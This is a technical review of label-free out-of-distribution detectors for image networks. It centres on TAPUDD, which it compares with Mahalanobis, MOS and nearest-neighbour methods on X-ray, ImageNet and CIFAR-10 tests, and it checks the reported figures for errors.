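For 9,811 X-rays, the expected number of clusters is about 10 with α = 1 and about 69 with α = 10. The features can lead to a different number, but that number depends on how well the clusters describe the training data. A cluster of scattered, unusual images would describe the data well and still let OOD inputs go undetected.

Linderman and colleagues' treatment of covariance matrices may be more useful for discovered clusters. They first tested whether the 1,000 classes of ImageNet share a covariance matrix in the features of a vision transformer. Estimates from a limited number of images would differ by chance even if the classes shared one, so the researchers simulated the size of these chance differences. The observed differences were systematically larger, which strengthens Müller and Hein's finding that class covariances differ by ruling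 out small samples as the whole explanation.

Their model gives each class its own matrix but pulls it towards the shared one. Apart from a small term for the uncertainty in the mean, the estimate for class k is

$$\tilde\Sigma_k=\frac{w\,\Sigma+N_k\,\Sigma_k}{w+N_k}$$

where Σ is the shared matrix and Σ_k is the matrix computed from the class alone. The weight w works like a number of imaginary images that follow the shared covariance. With w = 900, a class of 300 images gets a quarter of its estimate from its own data, and a class of 9,000 images gets ten elevenths. If the shared matrix has an inverse, so does every estimate, however small the class. The model learns the weight from the training data, so nobody has to set it by hand.

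Even with this correction, the full matrices could overfit when there were many features. Linderman and colleagues therefore also tried models that keep only the variances and drop the covariances. They found that a class with above-average variance in one direction tended to have it in nearly all directions, so in one of these models the variances of a class rise and fall together. They report that their models can improve on existing detectors, especially when classes differ in their covariances and each class has few training images.

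Small discovered clusters have the same two problems, singular covariance matrices and inflated distances. The correction needs only a group for each image, which can come from a GMM as well as from labels, so it would protect small clusters from both problems and make a large K less risky. It would not help if K is too small, because in the two-cluster data the single Gaussian accepts the empty midpoint even when its covariance matrix is estimated perfectly.

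## TAPUDD: combining many numbers of clusters

If no single number of clusters works everywhere, a detector can try several and combine the scores, as TAPUDD (Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection) does. Dua and colleagues released it in 2022 and published a revised version at the computer vision conference WACV in 2023. They use the same settings for every task, so a hospital could add the detector to a bone-age model without choosing K.

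### Twelve scores and five ways to combine them

TAPUDD runs TAP-Mahalanobis, the distance to the nearest cluster, with K = 1 to 10, 16 and 32 clusters. It therefore fits twelve Gaussian mixtures, with 103 clusters in total. Each new input gets twelve scores, and one of five rules combines them into a single number.

Dua and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the distance, so a score close to zero means that the input looks in-distribution. Apart from the plain average, every rule keeps a fixed number of scores, more than half of them, and averages those:

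- Average keeps all the scores.
- Trimmed average drops equally many from the top and the bottom.
- Top keeps the highest scores, which belong to the smallest distances.
- Bottom keeps the lowest scores.
- Seesaw keeps the highest scores if most of the scores are high, and the lowest ones otherwise.

Suppose that five values of K give an input the scores −4, −5, −6, −30 and −50, and that the rules keep three.

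| Rule | Scores kept | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | all five | −19 |
| Trimmed average | −5, −6, −30 | −13.7 |
| Top | −4, −5, −6 | −5 |
| Bottom | −6, −30, −50 | −28.7 |
| Seesaw | −4, −5, −6 | −5 |

With a threshold of −10, the top and seesaw rules accept this input and the other three flag it. Seesaw gives the same result as top here because three of the five scores are high. If the scores were −4, −5, −30, −40 and −50, seesaw would average the lowest three and give −40, while top would average the highest three and give −13.

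The paper gives no threshold for a high score in the seesaw rule. Wherever the threshold lies, the combined score jumps when the deciding score crosses it. With a threshold of −10, for example, the scores −4, −5, −9.9, −30 and −50 combine to −6.3, but changing −9.9 to −10.1 makes the result about −30.

Dua and colleagues keep eight of the twelve scores in their experiments. They find that the five rules perform similarly, with seesaw slightly ahead on X-rays and on two sets of scene photographs. Their main results all use the plain average. They report that the combined score is almost as good as the score from the best single K, so the benefit they claim is mainly protection against choosing a bad K.

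### Does a majority have to agree?

Averaging the scores can flag an input even when most values of K do not, because a few very low scores can pull the average down. In the example above, three of the five scores are above −10, but the scores of −30 and −50 lower the average to −19. Dua and colleagues write that combining the scores ensures that TAPUDD flags an input only if a majority of the values of K agree, but an average does not ensure this.

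With twelve scores and one common threshold, the rules differ in how many scores must cross the threshold before an input can be flagged. For the average and bottom rules, one extreme score is enough. The trimmed average drops the two lowest scores, so at least three must cross. The top rule drops the four lowest, so at least five must cross. Seesaw is the closest to a vote, but it always averages eight scores. If the scores for five values of K cross the threshold and the other seven don't, seesaw averages those seven with one that crosses, and that one can pull the average across the threshold.

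The scores also have different scales, because distances grow as clusters get smaller. For a new in-distribution bone X-ray, the average distance rises from 130 with K = 1 to 223 with 32 equal clusters. The standard deviation rises from about 16 to about 37, so the score for K = 32 influences the ranking of images more than twice as much as the score for K = 1.

Unequal clusters can make this much worse. Suppose one of the 32 clusters contains only 150 training images and lies far from the others. With K = 32, new images from this cluster have a distance of 966 on average. Even if such an image's other eleven distances are ordinary, the average of all twelve is about 209, compared with 147 for a typical image. The standard deviation of that average is at most about 20, so the detector will probably flag the image because of a single value of K.

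The same sensitivity also makes the average useful, because it lets the average flag an OOD input that has a small distance at one K but a large distance at another. In the earlier data with two separate clusters, the empty midpoint has a distance of 0 with K = 1 and 56 with K = 2. Their average is 28, which is high enough to flag the midpoint. In the data with 1% of images scattered around 20, an input at 20 has a distance of 66 with K = 1 and 0 with K = 2. The average is 33, which is also high enough to flag the input.

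This protection weakens if most values of K produce the same error. If all eleven values from K = 2 upwards gave the input at 20 a distance of 0, the average over twelve would be 5.5, only a little above a threshold of about 4. A majority vote would accept the input, since eleven of the twelve scores would look normal.

One could take a real vote by setting a separate threshold for each K on held-out images and counting how many scores exceed their thresholds. This would give every K equal weight, but it would ignore how far each score lies beyond its threshold.

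The recommended range of K also requires a large enough training set. In Dua and colleagues' anomaly test, each network was trained on only 5,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class. Ten equal clusters would have 500 images each, too few for an invertible covariance matrix with 512 features. The test stops at K = 4 and reports no combined score, so it evaluates only TAP-Mahalanobis on this third kind of task, reconstruction. With the best K, the average AUROC was 62.9%, compared with 58.4% for flagging images that the network reconstructs badly.

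### The artificial data and TAP-MOS

Dua and colleagues first tested TAPUDD on their two artificial datasets, with two and eight clusters. They compared it with TAP-MOS, a label-free version of a 2021 method by Huang and Li called MOS (Minimum Others Score). MOS divides the classes into groups and adds a category "others" to each group, for inputs that belong elsewhere. If p_k is the probability of "others" in group k, the score is

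$$D_{\text{MOS}}=\min_k p_k$$

The score is high only if every group assigns the input to "others". For example, if the three groups give "others" probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10, the score is 0.10, and the detector accepts the input as a member of the third group. TAP-MOS replaces the groups of classes with GMM clusters and trains a classifier to recognise them.

A classifier of this kind learns boundaries between clusters, but its training doesn't require a boundary on the outer side of the outermost cluster. In the two-cluster data, with centres at (5, 8) and (14, 8), the natural boundary is a line halfway between them. The point (−100, 8) is on the same side of that line as the first cluster, so TAP-MOS can assign it to that cluster with high confidence, even though its squared Mahalanobis distance with K = 2 is 30,625.

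The score maps match this explanation. TAP-MOS missed points beyond the outer clusters, while TAPUDD detected all OOD points. All five combination rules also detected the points that TAP-Mahalanobis misses at certain values of K. The only evidence is coloured maps, without detection rates.

The eight-cluster data are also hard to reproduce. Dua and colleagues list a covariance matrix for each cluster, but three of the eight are not valid covariance matrices. One has variances of 0.1 and a covariance of 0.2, which would mean a correlation of 2, above the maximum of 1. The points in the maps must therefore come from distributions other than those listed.

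### X-rays at twenty brightness levels

The main experiments use the bone-age X-rays in two tasks, predicting a child's gender and age. For each task, Dua and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks from different random seeds. They multiplied the brightness of the 1,400 test images by each of 20 factors from 0 to 6.5 and measured how well each detector separated the changed images from the originals.

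On the gender task, the 2022 preprint reports an average AUROC of 82.0% for TAPUDD, 81.7% for K = 8 alone, and 82.1% for the Mahalanobis distance with class labels. Detectors based on the network's outputs did much worse, with softmax confidence, for example, averaging 67.8%. Measuring distances in the features therefore helps a lot in this test, while combining twelve values of K adds at most 0.3 points.

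Even that small advantage is an error of arithmetic. Averaging the 20 printed results for TAPUDD gives 81.7%, exactly the same as for K = 8. The printed averages for FPR95 contain larger errors:

| Detector, gender task (2022 preprint) | FPR95 as printed | FPR95 recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| TAPUDD | 46.5% | 50.8% |
| TAP-Mahalanobis, K = 8 | 81.7% | 51.6% |
| TAP-MOS, K = 8 | 62.0% | 90.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance with labels | 48.6% | 48.6% |

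After correction, the detector with labels is ahead of TAPUDD by about two points, although TAPUDD is first in the printed figures. The printed averages for K = 8 and TAP-MOS are identical to those in a neighbouring table for another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which suggests a copying mistake. The real difference between TAPUDD and K = 8 is less than one point, although TAPUDD is 35 points ahead in the printed table.

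Dua and colleagues replaced the gender results in the published version. TAPUDD and TAP-Mahalanobis with K = 2 now both have an average AUROC of 81.5%, and the distance with labels averages 81.3%. The average FPR95 values in the published supplement are 48.8%, 49.2% and 49.8%, which match the individual results. TAPUDD is now slightly ahead of the distance with labels, whereas it was slightly behind in the earlier version. At double brightness, the AUROC of each of the three varied by 4 to 5 points between networks, so differences this small do not show that any of them is better.

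Combining scores may still make detection more consistent. At the highest brightness in the preprint, FPR95 averaged 6.3% with K = 8 and 3.6% with TAPUDD, and the standard deviation between networks was 14.9 points with K = 8 and 5.9 with TAPUDD. K = 8 must have failed on one or a few networks where TAPUDD did better. In the published version, the comparison with K = 2 is less clear. TAPUDD had a slightly lower standard deviation, at 3.0 points instead of 4.0, but a slightly worse average, at 2.7% instead of 2.4%.

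### Predicting age

Because the age task has no classes, Dua and colleagues compared TAPUDD with methods that estimate how uncertain a prediction is. A deep ensemble trains several networks, ten in this case, from different starting weights and uses disagreement between their predictions as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, switching off random parts of it each time, and measures the disagreement between runs.

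TAPUDD had an average AUROC of 84.3%, compared with 84.2% for K = 8, 77.8% for the deep ensemble and 72.2% for TAP-MOS. Dropout averaged 31.0%, far worse than chance, because its predictions varied less on very bright images than on normal ones. TAPUDD needs only one trained network, so it takes less compute than the ensemble of ten, and it performed better on this test.

The advantage over the ensemble depends on the brightness and the measure. The next table gives the published results at eight of the 20 brightness levels.

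| Brightness factor | Gender, TAPUDD AUROC | Gender, TAPUDD FPR95 | Age, TAPUDD AUROC | Age, deep ensemble AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 88.8% | 57.0% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 93.0% | 55.1% | 50.7% |
| 0.8 | 51.9% | 95.1% | 49.2% | 50.5% |
| 1.2 | 54.6% | 93.5% | 57.8% | 50.3% |
| 1.6 | 68.9% | 83.2% | 78.6% | 58.6% |
| 2.0 | 80.8% | 67.4% | 91.7% | 75.8% |
| 3.0 | 94.6% | 28.0% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
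| 6.5 | 99.2% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

On the age task, TAPUDD's lead is largest for very dark images and for images between 1.4 and 2 times normal brightness. The ensemble is slightly better at 4 times normal brightness and above. Averaged over all brightness levels, FPR95 is 42.3% for TAPUDD and 44.1% for the ensemble, a much smaller difference than in AUROC.

TAPUDD is close to chance on both tasks when the changes are mild. At a brightness factor of 1.2, the gender detector accepts 93.5% of the changed images, compared with 95% of normal images. Even at double brightness, it accepts two thirds of them. This is not visible in the averages because ten of the 20 levels have a factor of 2 or more. One other level has a factor of 1, where the "changed" images are identical to the originals and AUROC is 50% by definition.

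Failing to detect mild changes would matter little if the networks still made accurate predictions on the changed images. Dua and colleagues report accuracy only for unchanged X-rays, so their results don't show whether this is the case. Santomartino and colleagues found that small changes in brightness and contrast increased another bone-age model's errors, so it would be unwise to assume that mild changes are harmless.

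At a factor of 0, every image becomes the same black picture, so a detector accepts either all of them or none. TAPUDD flagged the black picture on all ten gender networks and all ten age networks. In the preprint, softmax confidence accepted it on nine of the ten gender networks. Testing on a black picture is useful for a hospital because a scanner fault could plausibly produce a blank image.

Another error affects the comparison with a single K. The supplement gives K = 8 an average FPR95 of 73.2% on the age task, far worse than TAPUDD's 42.3%, which doesn't fit with their nearly equal AUROCs. At three times normal brightness, Dua and colleagues report an FPR95 of 76.7% for K = 8 in the supplement and an AUROC of 99.0% in the main paper. Every OOD image accepted at the 95% threshold is ranked as more in-distribution than at least 5% of the ID images. If 76.7% of OOD images are accepted,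 at least 0.05 × 76.7%, or 3.8%, of all ID–OOD pairs are in the wrong order, so AUROC cannot exceed 96.2%. At least one of the two numbers must be wrong, so the large gap in FPR95 is not good evidence that combining scores helps.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is a harder test because its 1,000 classes cover many kinds of object. Dua and colleagues used a pretrained ResNetv2-101 and trained only its final layer on ImageNet. The OOD images came from iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures.

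| Detector (2022) | iNaturalist AUROC | SUN AUROC | Places AUROC | Textures AUROC | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 87.7% | 78.2% | 76.7% | 74.5% | 79.3% | 76.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance with labels | 59.6% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 75.0% | 67.3% | 82.7% |
| MOS | 98.2% | 92.0% | 89.1% | 81.3% | 90.1% | 39.9% |
| TAPUDD | 70.0% | 70.5% | 67.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 64.9% |

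TAPUDD beat the Mahalanobis distance with labels on all four collections. It also detected Textures much better than any other method, with an FPR95 of 10.9%. But its average AUROC ranked sixth among the seven detectors in the study. Its average FPR95 ranked third because the low value on Textures brought the average down. On the other three collections, TAPUDD accepted 83% of the OOD images on average, compared with 75% for softmax confidence.

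A plausible explanation is that TAPUDD uses at most 32 clusters for 1,000 classes. With K = 32, each cluster covers about 31 classes on average. Clusters this broad can exclude a close-up of a texture but may include an unfamiliar plant or room.

It is not clear why TAPUDD did better than the detector with labels. The two differ in the number of Gaussians, whether each Gaussian has its own covariance matrix, and whether they use labels. The comparison has no separate result for K = 1, so it does not show how much of the improvement a single Gaussian would provide.

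### Should Textures be the easiest to detect?

Dua and colleagues argue that average performance is the wrong way to judge these detectors. Their argument has three steps:

1. To a human observer, Textures looks less like ImageNet than the other three collections do.
2. A plot of the features along the directions of greatest variance shows most Textures images outside the densest regions of ImageNet. The other collections overlap these regions more.
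3. A reliable detector should therefore find Textures the most foreign of the four.

Only TAPUDD and the Mahalanobis distance with labels gave Textures the highest AUROC. The paper concludes that TAPUDD is the better of these two and that the other detectors, including MOS, are less reliable.

The expectation makes sense for brightness. An X-ray at six times normal brightness has undergone more of the same change than one at double brightness, so it would be odd for a detector to give it a lower out-of-distribution score. Photographs of a plant, a bedroom and a piece of knitted fabric can't be ordered on such a scale. A plant can be easy to detect as out-of-distribution because it has features that no ImageNet class has, even if the photograph as a whole looks ordinary.

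The order is also a poor measure of whether a detector works, because all four collections are supposed to be OOD. MOS fails the ranking test partly because it detects iNaturalist so well, with an AUROC of 98.2% compared with 70.0% for TAPUDD. A nearly useless detector with an AUROC of 51% on three collections and 52% on Textures would pass the test, while one with 99.9% on iNaturalist and 99.8% on the rest would fail.

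The plot is also not independent evidence for distance-based detectors, because it uses the same features in which they measure distance. Some agreement between them is to be expected. The plot also shows only the directions of greatest variance, but Kamoi and Kobayashi found that Mahalanobis detection can depend on directions with little variance.

Results from newer networks weaken the argument further. Müller and Hein tested detectors on both iNaturalist and Textures in 2025, with the following FPR95 for the Mahalanobis distance with labels:

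| Network | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 1.4% | 30.4% |
| SwinV2-B | 3.5% | 41.5% |
| DeiT3-B16 | 5.5% | 47.0% |

Textures is now much harder to detect than iNaturalist. All 14 detectors in the comparison detect iNaturalist better than Textures on all three networks. By the 2022 criterion, the Mahalanobis distance would now count as unreliable, even though it detects both collections better than it did on the older network. Which collection is most foreign therefore depends on the network's features and can't be determined by looking at the images.

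Müller and Hein add that most OOD collections in the OpenOOD benchmark, which includes iNaturalist and Textures, contain some images that belong to ImageNet classes. A detector should accept these images, but the test counts them as OOD, so a low AUROC can also come from wrong labels.

### CIFAR-10 against tuned detectors

Dua and colleagues also tested TAPUDD on the ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10 that Lee and colleagues had released with the original Mahalanobis detector. They averaged over all twelve values of K and compared the result with several detectors that use labels. The table gives the AUROC on four of the six OOD collections.

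| Detector (2022) | SVHN | LSUN, resized | TinyImageNet, resized | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 86.4% |
| ODIN, tuned on OOD images | 96.7% | 94.1% | 94.0% | 85.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance with labels, tuned on OOD images | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 88.2% |
| Gram matrices | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 79.0% |
| TAP-Mahalanobis, K = 8 | 92.8% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 88.2% |
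| TAPUDD | 93.4% | 96.4% | 94.3% | 88.9% |

TAPUDD beat softmax confidence on all six OOD collections. It was the best detector on CIFAR-100, the only clearly near-OOD collection, beating the tuned Mahalanobis detector by less than a point. The Mahalanobis detector did much better than TAPUDD on the other five, but it had the advantage of being tuned on samples from each OOD collection.

But tuning doesn't explain the whole difference. The paper names only ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector as tuned on OOD images, yet the best detector on the five easier collections was one based on Gram matrices, which compares correlations between a network's channels with those seen in training. Like the tuned Mahalanobis detector, it uses several layers, so part of its advantage may come from the earlier layers, which TAPUDD doesn't use.

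A fairer comparison is with the untuned Mahalanobis distance on the final features. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that it had an AUROC of 93.9% on SVHN, both with labels and with a single Gaussian. They appear to have used the same network, since the results for confidence and ODIN are identical. TAPUDD's twelve mixtures, with 103 clusters, scored slightly lower at 93.4%, so they were no better than one Gaussian on this test.

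Over the six collections, TAPUDD averaged 93.6% and K = 8 averaged 93.3%. Combining the scores helped on five and slightly hurt on the sixth, a version of LSUN made by cropping the images instead of shrinking them.

### Other detectors that need no labels

Kamoi and Kobayashi's single-Gaussian score of 2020 was post-hoc and needed no class labels, and TAPUDD includes it as the case K = 1. Dua and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that no earlier detector had both properties.

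A second method appeared in April 2022, three months before the TAPUDD preprint. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) compares an input directly with the stored training features, without fitting any clusters:

1. Compute the features of all training inputs and divide each vector by its length.
2. Do the same for the new input to get a vector z.
3. Sort the training vectors by their Euclidean distance from z.
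4. Use the distance to the k-th nearest one as the score:

$$r_k(z)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

5. Flag the input if this distance exceeds a threshold.

Here, k is the number of neighbours and K is the number of clusters. Salehi and colleagues list the method's inputs as the training data, a trained network, the new input and a threshold. The list does not include class labels, so the method would also work on a network that predicts age.

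Suppose there are two features, so the normalised vectors lie on a circle. The training vectors are at 10, 12, 15, 70, 72 and 75 degrees, and k is 2. A new vector at 13 degrees is 2 degrees from its second-nearest neighbour and scores 0.03. A new vector at 40 degrees is 28 degrees from its second-nearest neighbour and scores 0.48. The detector can therefore flag the vector at 40 degrees, which lies in the gap between the two groups and which a single Gaussian would miss.

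This method doesn't assume a shape for the data or require a choice of K, but it does have a setting, k. With k = 1, a single odd training image makes every input close to it look familiar. A larger k reduces this problem by requiring several training images nearby, but it can also make members of a small, genuine group look unfamiliar, because if the group has fewer than k images, some of the neighbours must come from outside it.

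For the bone X-rays, storing every training vector takes about 1.5 times as much memory as TAPUDD. With 128 features each, the 9,811 vectors contain about 1.26 million numbers, while the means and covariance matrices of TAPUDD's 103 clusters contain about 860,000. For larger datasets, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* notes that approximate search finds neighbours among billions of images within milliseconds. A hospital with privacy concerns might still prefer clusters, because the hospital can delete individual patients' features after fitting.

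In recent results from Müller and Hein, nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 48.9% over 44 ImageNet models, compared with 42.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance with labels and 34.9% with normalised features. On eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, the averages were 50.9% for nearest neighbours, 52.5% for the plain distance and 44.1% for the normalised one. The FPR95 of nearest neighbours, which doesn't use labels, was therefore 7 to 14 points higher than that of the normalised distance, although the two methods differ in more than their use of labels.

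The results differ widely between networks, which the averages do not show. On the ViT-B16-augreg, whose features fit the Gaussian model well, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 25.7%, compared with 54.3% for nearest neighbours. On the ResNet50 with contrastive training, nearest neighbours did better, with 47.0% compared with 95.5% for the plain distance.

Dua and colleagues did not compare TAPUDD with nearest neighbours, and their X-ray tables do not report the single Gaussian separately. On age prediction, they compared it only with methods that estimate uncertainty from varying predictions and with TAP-MOS, which they built themselves. Their results show that distances between features can detect strongly altered X-rays without labels, but Dua and colleagues did not test whether TAPUDD does this better than the simpler label-free detectors that already existed.
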